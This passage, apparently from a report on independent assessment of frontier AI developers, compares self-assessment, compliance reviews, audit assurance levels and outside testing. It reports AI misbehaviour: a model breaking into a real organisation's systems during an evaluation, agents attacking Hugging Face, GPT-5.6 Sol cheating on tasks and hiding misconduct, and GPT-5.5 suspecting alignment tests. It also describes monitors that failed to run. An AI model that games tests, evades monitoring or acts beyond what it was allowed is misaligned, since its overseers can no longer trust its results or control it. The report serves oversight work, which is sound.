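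In the newer framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date, and to assessing the framework itself at least once every 12 months. It promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, but makes no such promise about the yearly assessment. It "may solicit and obtain" advice from outside experts, so people outside the company are not guaranteed a chance to object.

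The board committee appears to have used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that management had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. Without such staff, the committee would depend on management to tell it what to ask about.

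The campaign also found a problem that outsiders could see. OpenAI had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing text sets out no safeguards for such a model. It then placed Astra at that level while the April 2025 text was still in force. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and it was applying extra controls to Astra in the meantime. Those controls may have been good, but OpenAI could not assess them against the framework, which had no requirements for a Critical model.

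Google DeepMind ties its internal reviews to releases. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff test whether models have reached "critical capability levels", the company's name for capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which a governance body inside Google must find adequate before general release. That version also extended the reviews to some large internal deployments. The company has published accounts of its findings with major models, such as the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, but the people who write the safety case and those who judge it all work for Google.

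Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to a different kind of review, which assesses the framework itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, has the developer reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if something changes that could undermine the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Under OpenAI's version, if the company finds that it has not adhered to the framework, it must write and carry out a plan to correct that. The developer still does the assessment itself, and while the EU's AI Office receives reports on individual models, the public may get only summaries. Still, assessing adequacy and adherence separately makes it harder for a company to answer the easier question and imply that it has answered the other.

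### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, contains the best public evidence so far on how these assessments go wrong. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people with access to those platforms generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have shown the blocking was off.

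Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, nine months into this period, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. In August the company corrected the February rating to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, calls the correction "a quiet retroactive downgrade". It was quiet in that most coverage led with something else, but Anthropic did publish it, and few companies revise a favourable assessment of themselves.

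The team rated only the surfaces on its list, which did not include the platforms. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic deliberately skewed the February rating. A challenger who read the whole draft would have found no error, so challengers should ask about scope first. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere without its knowledge.

Anthropic learned of other failures from outside the company. In April 2026 a tip led it to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable. In the same month one of its models broke into a real organisation's systems during an evaluation. That incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, and Anthropic began searching its evaluation records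 two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar is arguing a case, but the dates support his view that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incident.

OpenAI's monitoring failed in much the same way. The company had stressed the importance of monitoring models used internally, and it runs programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI admitted these programs did not run on the evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies had a control that worked in most places and staff who knew it existed. They would both have passed a self-assessment that checked whether the control existed, but having to list every place where it was switched off might have revealed the gaps.

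Anthropic has also tried using a model as the challenger. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model returned a review that found the section it examined largely faithful but made three criticisms: one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", the draft included too little about repeated failures in a system for keeping certain data out of training, and Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had lacked time to deal with the first two in more detail.

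No human reviewer could search that much material so quickly, and the exercise revealed that senior staff had disagreed over one of the ratings, which readers would not otherwise have learned. The review was still only weakly independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its question and decided what to do with the answer, and the review was about whether Anthropic's own models can be trusted.

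### Outside checks on government departments

British government departments used to report on their own cyber security through a yearly questionnaire. In April 2023 the government replaced this with GovAssure, in which a department rates its critical systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework and an independent reviewer then examines the ratings and evidence.

The National Audit Office (2025), which audits public spending for Parliament, described the early results in *Government cyber resilience*. Reviewers had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, with several fundamental controls at a low level of maturity. The results show that years of self-reporting had left basic weaknesses in place on these systems. They don't measure how far departments had overrated themselves, because the old questionnaire followed a different standard. The auditors also counted at least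 228 ageing systems in use across departments, and found that the government did not know how vulnerable these were. As with Anthropic's contractor platforms, some of the largest unknowns were in systems that no one had assessed.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry has a longer record of self-assessment. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety, and they reported their own progress. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside verification of those reports or expel members that fell short.

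King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether joining led members to pollute less. They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that US law requires plants to file. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly.

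The comparison is hard to interpret because firms chose whether to join. A firm might join just when it expects its pollution to rise, which would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, it predicts each plant's membership from the characteristics of the firm's other plants. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme, in a period when pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year. The method works only if conditions at a firm's other plants affect a plant's pollution solely through membership, which is debatable. Still, neither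 of two quite different approaches showed the improvement that members were reporting.

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimating that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. One plausible explanation is that self-regulation worked where firms had their own reason to want the result. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant and kills its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

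The association began requiring members to obtain certification from outside auditors only after the periods that the pollution studies cover. The studies are therefore evidence about self-reporting without an outside check, and they do not establish how much such a check would have added.

### How far the comparison goes

If the explanation about incentives is right, it applies fairly directly to AI, because developers also have more reason to guard against their own losses than against harm to the public. Their self-assessments would then likely be more reliable about ordinary thieves than about rare and expensive attackers, and least reliable about harms that fall entirely on others.

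Membership alone is also weak evidence of safe practice. A chemical firm could display the Responsible Care logo while its emissions rose. Similarly, a developer can publish a framework and a favourable assessment while a control is switched off.

Some of the evidence from the chemical industry doesn't transfer to AI. Economists could test Responsible Care because plants had to report their releases every year, but there is no comparable data on attempted thefts of model weights or failed safeguards. Responsible Care also had well over a hundred members, so a poor performer could go unnoticed, whereas journalists and rivals watch every large AI developer closely. That scrutiny may make developers more careful, but it may equally make them more reluctant to publish a poor rating.

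GovAssure is closer in method, since it uses outcomes and indicators like those on the rating sheet and has departments assess themselves before an outside review. However, departments do not compete for customers, and the centre of government could require them to take part.

### Why self-assessment is still worth having

An outsider would have struggled to investigate the contractor platforms as Anthropic did. The company used a model to screen every message people sent during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. The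 Next Web took all these figures from Anthropic's own account, so the conclusion needs checking. A reviewer can now do that by rereading 62 transcripts instead of searching 133 million exchanges.

Access also helps with more routine tasks. In the invented rating sheet, an insider can inspect all 212 accounts in an afternoon and be sure of finding the 14 that never expire. An assessor who may see only a random sample of 20 accounts has about a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and would need a sample of about 40 to raise that to 95 per cent.

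The developer can also repeat a self-assessment whenever something changes. For example, it can re-rate its access controls on the day it opens a new data centre, when an outside review might be months away.

A written rating also gives a later assessor a claim to test. If the developer reports 14 exceptions, the assessor can sample the 198 accounts that supposedly expire. Finding a fifteenth exception there would cast doubt on whoever compiled the list and give the assessor reason to look harder at the other four ratings. Anthropic's February rating was wrong, but it was still useful in this way. The company had published its rating of "very low" with reasons, so it had a specific claim to correct in August.

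## How an independent review works

The developer in the invented rating sheet says it meets four of its five outcomes on weight theft and misses one. An outsider could check this by reading a few policies or by spending months trying to copy the weights, and might call either one an independent review. Readers therefore need to know what a reviewer did to reach a conclusion.

### Reviewing compliance

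A compliance review, the narrowest kind, checks whether a company follows its safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) divide such a review into six decisions and suggest three options for each.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
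| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| On what evidence | Published documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, system logs and tests of models |
| By what method | Grade the framework's own wording | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls for each objective |
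| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for customers, industry bodies and governments | A public summary, with fuller results for the same groups in confidence |
| What follows a failure | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a wider set of key areas complies |
| When | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

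The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Homewood and colleagues also consider consultancies, AI audit firms, security testers and law firms. Law firms are good at interviewing, and in many countries legal privilege would protect what they find. That may make staff more candid, but it fits poorly with a review meant to inform outsiders. A joint team fills gaps in expertise but makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. A security testing firm is probably the most useful partner for reviewing weight protection.

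The result depends most on which evidence the reviewer sees. A reviewer limited to charts and minutes would read the invented developer's policy that all access expires and agree with its security team that the access outcome was met. That reviewer would miss the 14 accounts without an end date, which appear only in the access system. But the more records a reviewer sees, the more can leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers are only a small share of the third parties that companies deal with, but attackers target them too. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

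The simplest method is to grade each commitment as written, which is cheap and easy to follow but doesn't clarify vague commitments. The alternative is to turn each commitment into an objective with controls beneath it. In the paper's example, the objective is that a safety case stays accurate after release, and the controls include two named people who monitor the case and a quarterly review of the threat model. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records any that are missing. Writing the controls takes time, and they can become too rigid when the risks change. Homewood and colleagues also describe grading each process for maturity on a five-step scale, but think this goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

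Companies have reason to disclose little, because a bad result damages their reputation and a detailed one may help an attacker. Operators of nuclear power stations may announce that their international association has reviewed a plant, but the findings stay confidential, so the public has almost nothing to rely on. In 2025, G42 promised annual external reviews. It does not appear to have published one by November 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether it held one privately or not at all.

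A company can promise that if it fails a review, it will delay releases until it complies in key areas. But Homewood and colleagues would let the company first choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept, so a developer under pressure to release could reject the finding that stood in its way. Companies can also abuse the timing of reviews. Without a schedule, a company may call in the reviewer when it expects a good result. A fixed date encourages staff to tidy up beforehand. If reviews are tied to major releases, this is useful because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest, but the reviewer will face pressure to finish by the release date.

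Some evidence from other industries suggests that reviews are worth this effort. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees worked better when they expected an audit, and some told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers. Other employees hold back because they fear retaliation or think nothing will change. The company's lawyers may also worry that a written finding will later help prove negligence.

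Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could already manage either a minimalist review or a more ambitious one. The minimalist version seems reasonable for practice on a first attempt, but it would be misleading as public assurance because a developer could pass it with every control switched off.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader review. The auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The review would therefore assess whether those systems and practices are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own policies.

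The audit covers misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor examines the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together, because good safeguards on a public product are weak evidence that the servers storing the model weights are secure. The auditor includes hardware because the company may have used computing power it cannot account for on a model it has not disclosed.

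Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet written a generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for such audits. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the field's growth. They are still frank about what auditors can't do yet, most clearly in their four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
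|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several model versions through an interface, limited internal material on one system, statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policy and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
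| 2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, unredacted safety cases, decision and incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, selective reporting of tests, basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
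| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

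Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose and very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and they imagine governments using it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

In a level 1 audit, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. In a level 2 audit, the auditor still uses those statements to save time, but draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. Both kinds of audit can find mistakes, but neither is likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive the auditor.

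The forecasts have held up in part. Level 1 audits already existed, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first. The level 2 forecast is harder to judge. The nearest public example may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It went beyond released products to the companies' own use of their models, as a level 2 audit should. However, it covered one kind of risk over one month, so even a favourable conclusion would not show whether the model weights were safe from theft. The METR team that began work inside Anthropic in October 2026 has some of the access that level 3 requires, but level 3 also requires years of continuous monitoring and the authority to look anywhere, so the forecast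 of early 2027 seems optimistic.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants describe the strength of a conclusion as either reasonable or limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then state a positive opinion, such as that a company's accounts are fairly presented. Annual audits work this way. To give limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures are consistent, then state a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. Accountants often review half-yearly accounts this way. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because an audit can miss a carefully concealed fraud.

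A negative conclusion is honest but easy to misread, because the significance of "we found no problem" depends on how good the search was. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion of this kind for level 1, in which an imaginary auditor tests a system through an interface for three weeks and finds no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A newspaper could easily shorten that to "auditors find model safe".

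Brundage and colleagues' sample for level 2 is positive but narrow. The auditor confirms that the company's evaluations gave the same results when repeated and that the company followed its own procedure for one release. Brundage and colleagues take the word "limited" for level 1 from existing practice, and admit that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields. Their higher levels do not correspond neatly to reasonable assurance, so auditors should state which scale their report uses.

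### Confirming the developer's work or testing it another way

Besides examining the work more closely, a reviewer can use different methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmation, in which the reviewer examines the developer's own work, from what it calls robustness, in which the reviewer applies their own methods.

To confirm a developer's claims, a reviewer may rerun its tests, which can expose a scoring error or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. The reviewer may also judge whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology and show little about whether a model could help make a weapon. Or the reviewer may check the whole argument, from evidence to conclusion, for unchecked assumptions. A reviewer who reads only documents learns how a safeguard should work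 but can miss that it is switched off.

A reviewer using other methods may test abilities that the developer never considered, or attack the safeguards. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such attacks take time and depend on the tester's skill, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. A result is more credible when two different methods agree on it than when the reviewer repeats the same method.

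The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But the developer usually judges that distance from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will choose confirmation for a model that needs a more thorough review.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Anyone can download their weights and train them further, so a criminal could train the models to stop refusing dangerous requests. To assess this risk before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested whether it reached the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

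METR (2025) reviewed the method of these experiments under narrow terms set by OpenAI. METR could recommend further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, but only if OpenAI could carry out the recommendation within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini, and then questioned the researchers.

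METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so ProtocolQA could well decide whether a later model counted as High. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added instructions with deliberate mistakes to the dangerous training data. It also explained the resources it assumed a criminal would have.

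OpenAI did not settle the most important dispute, which was over how it classifies a model as High. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The review therefore improved the tests without showing readers what result would have counted as failure. METR classed five of the urgent recommendations as implemented and the one on criteria as partly addressed. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations overall, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

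METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, and METR did. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the removal left readers with less evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

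Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, relying mainly on its survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR found that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 per cent. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the true probability could have been 40 per cent, which is not very low.

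Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that staff had faced strong pressure, though it had read only summaries of these exchanges. It objected that Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. Anthropic had also opened the survey by telling staff that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

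METR also had a deeper objection that a better survey would not have answered. Anthropic had argued that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and that this might be dangerous too.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own measurements of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. No reviewer can have evidence from public use before a release, so the same review in February might well have ended differently.

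The review led to at least two planned corrections. METR expected Anthropic to state that one respondent had not answered directly, and to add the word "modest" where the report described improvements to the model's tools. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed these changes, and recommends the first. METR (2026) had also published two versions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model. This is good practice, because readers don't learn what was wrong if a reviewer publishes only after the developer has made corrections. Anthropic asked for no redactions but could have vetoed publication, a power METR wants to remove from future reviews.

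### Testing the protection of model weights

A reviewer of the hypothetical developer can write one test for each of the five outcomes on the rating sheet and decide in advance which result would contradict the developer's rating.

| Outcome and developer's rating | Reviewer's test | Result that would contradict the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is (met) | Trace ten of the 31 listed copies to where they are stored. Then search the storage, and the cloud provider's own inventory, for copies and trace them back to the list | A copy that is not on the list |
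| Only people and systems that need the weights can reach them (partly met) | Take the list of all 212 users directly from the access system, and try to log in with accounts that should have expired | A shared account, or an expired account that still works |
| An intruder cannot take a usable copy out (met) | Compare today's settings with those in May, then have the reviewer's own tester repeat the May test | A usable copy leaves the network |
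| The developer notices an attempt in time (met) | Run a third drill from a site that the first two did not use, on a date known to only one executive | The copying finishes before staff stop it |
| The defences withstand a realistic attack (met) | Read the hired team's contract and original notes, interview the team without the developer present, and retry the routes that came closest | The contract ruled out a method the criminals would use, or a route now works |

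The first test runs in both directions because tracing listed copies to their storage shows that the list is accurate, but not that it is complete. Checking for completeness requires starting from the storage and looking for copies missing from the list.

The second test uses the full list of accounts because a sample of 40 would miss a single undisclosed exception among the other 198 about four times in five.

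A level 1 review could include few of these tests. Its main technical evidence comes from using the model through an interface, which reveals nothing about how well the developer guards the weights. The reviewer would have to depend on documents and interviews, and an honest conclusion might read:

> Between 6 and 24 July we read the developer's rating sheet, its exception record and the hired team's report, and interviewed five security staff. Nothing we read or heard suggests that the ratings for 30 June are wrong. We carried out no tests of our own. We relied on the developer's statement that its list of copies is complete, and did not contact the cloud provider.

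At level 2 the reviewer could carry out all five tests and say considerably more:

> Between July and October we tested all five outcomes. In our opinion the developer's ratings for 30 June were correct. The developer met its target for four outcomes and missed it for access, because 14 accounts had no end date. We found no other exceptions among its 212 users. The cloud provider did not let us inspect its buildings, so we relied on its inventory for nine copies. We consider the target too low for the larger model, which foreign intelligence services are likely to want. This opinion covers two named models at the listed sites. It lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the developer makes any change listed in the annex.

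Most of the level 2 opinion concerns adherence, but the sentence about intelligence services concerns adequacy. A reviewer hired only to check compliance would have had to leave that sentence out, and a board that read only the ratings would not learn that the developer had prepared for theft by the wrong kind of attacker.

### When a conclusion expires

The annex is needed because the opinion, like a safety case, holds only for the sites and controls that the reviewer examined. A new monitoring system, for example, would undermine the drill results but perhaps not the encryption test. The annex should therefore link each possible change to the part of the opinion it would undermine, so that the developer can have that part retested without repeating the whole review.

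Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, for example if the company loosens a filter or connects the same model to a new tool. They propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor changes in settings and behaviour between audits. A certificate would stay valid only while its stated conditions held. Similarly, aviation rules require an organisation to apply to have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

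It is hard to decide which changes should require a new review. Accountants have working thresholds for how large an error must be to count as material, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI, such as how much more capable a model must become before an auditor has to return. A strict rule would cancel the certificate whenever an engineer adjusted a setting, while a loose one would keep it in force after changes that had made it false.

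METR's reviews show how quickly a review can fall behind a developer's newest model. Its review of Anthropic's February report took nine weeks from the formal start to publication on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to it. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, and METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November. METR had published an evaluation of another new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, before either review came out.

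## What an assessor can conclude with little or no access

METR could review Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments because both companies gave it unpublished material. Many outsiders get no such material. Others get black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With grey-box access they also see some of the model's internals or the company's documents, and with white-box access they see all the internals, including the weights.

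These terms mostly describe how much an assessor sees of a model, which can differ greatly from how much it sees of the company. Anyone can download and examine the gpt-oss weights without learning anything about how OpenAI guards the weights it hasn't released. To check a promise about weight protection, an assessor needs to see access lists and logs and talk to staff, but doesn't need the weights.

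### Grading the published text

An assessor with no access can still read the framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the source of the 18 per cent median score. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (which includes securing model weights) and governing the process.

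A company scores zero on any criterion its framework doesn't mention, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disputes a score can point to the sentence it thinks they misread. Publishing this is useful because most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third.

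Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. To show what is achievable, Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. In the latest version of the paper, the ceiling is 51 per cent overall. In governance it is 75 per cent and the median score is 20, so a typical company could more than triple its score by adopting commitments that its rivals have already made. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 28 per cent, because even the best scores there are low.

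Even the latest version grades Anthropic's policy of May 2025, because the scoring closed before Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. Other developers have also revised their frameworks since then, so several scores apply to texts no longer in force.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the study scores what companies disclose rather than what they do. A careful company with a short document will score too low, and a company that breaks detailed promises will score too high. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. The scores also don't reflect how good a promised process is, so a company earns credit for committing to an outside audit even if it then hires an incompetent auditor.

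The assessors chose criteria that they think companies ought to address in public, so it seems fair to conclude from a low score that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. The wording also matters legally, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a vague framework contains few commitments that a developer could violate.

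The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do, including their safety research and model cards. The edition that Stelling and colleagues compared with their own work had 33 indicators in six domains and rated Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, at 21 per cent to 20, because its framework covers possible threats and monitoring after release in more detail. Their findings are closer to the institute's on what is missing, as both they and the index's summer 2026 edition found weak limits on risk and little independent scrutiny. They scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and gave seven of the twelve zero for involving internal audit.

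A grader can establish that a commitment is too vague for the company to break, or that the company has made none. But a grader who concludes that the model weights are safe because the framework describes good controls has no evidence for that.

### Testing a model from outside

In June 2026 METR published a note on GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. OpenAI had given METR access through an interface to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without its usual safeguards. METR could read the models' raw chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. It also received a set-up guide for outside assessors and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This was more than black-box access, but METR still saw almost nothing of the company itself.

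METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

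It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI's figures has less reason to accept it.

METR learned about OpenAI's practices mainly from what OpenAI told it, including reports of incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to hide it. METR took some comfort from these reports, reasoning that a company able to catch crude misconduct would probably also catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, outsiders could not tell whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says that settling this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, and that testing a model before release is not enough.

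OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the note. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusions or the tone in response. However, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers about this right and warned them not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI may never have used the right, but readers of a favourable note cannot tell whether it would have blocked an unfavourable conclusion.

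Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes other drawbacks of testing only the finished model. Serious harm may happen while a company is using a model internally, before any outsider tests it. The Hugging Face attack arose at this stage. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do more embedded work, but the timing of the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

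Apollo has also found direct evidence of models recognising tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release or cause it to lose an ability. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. A reader who saw only the answers would have missed these signs and been more reassured than the evidence justified.

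Assessors can solve some problems of black-box testing without more access to the company. For example, a developer that can read the test questions might train its next model on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot run by AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Hiding the prompts makes a good score more credible, though the score is still evidence only about the model, not about the company's practices.

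European regulators may get much more access. The EU's AI Act refers to access through an interface and by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules specify that this means access to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a developer's employees can reach. The institute supports the change because interface tests cannot reveal some of the most serious risks.

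### What a good test result leaves out

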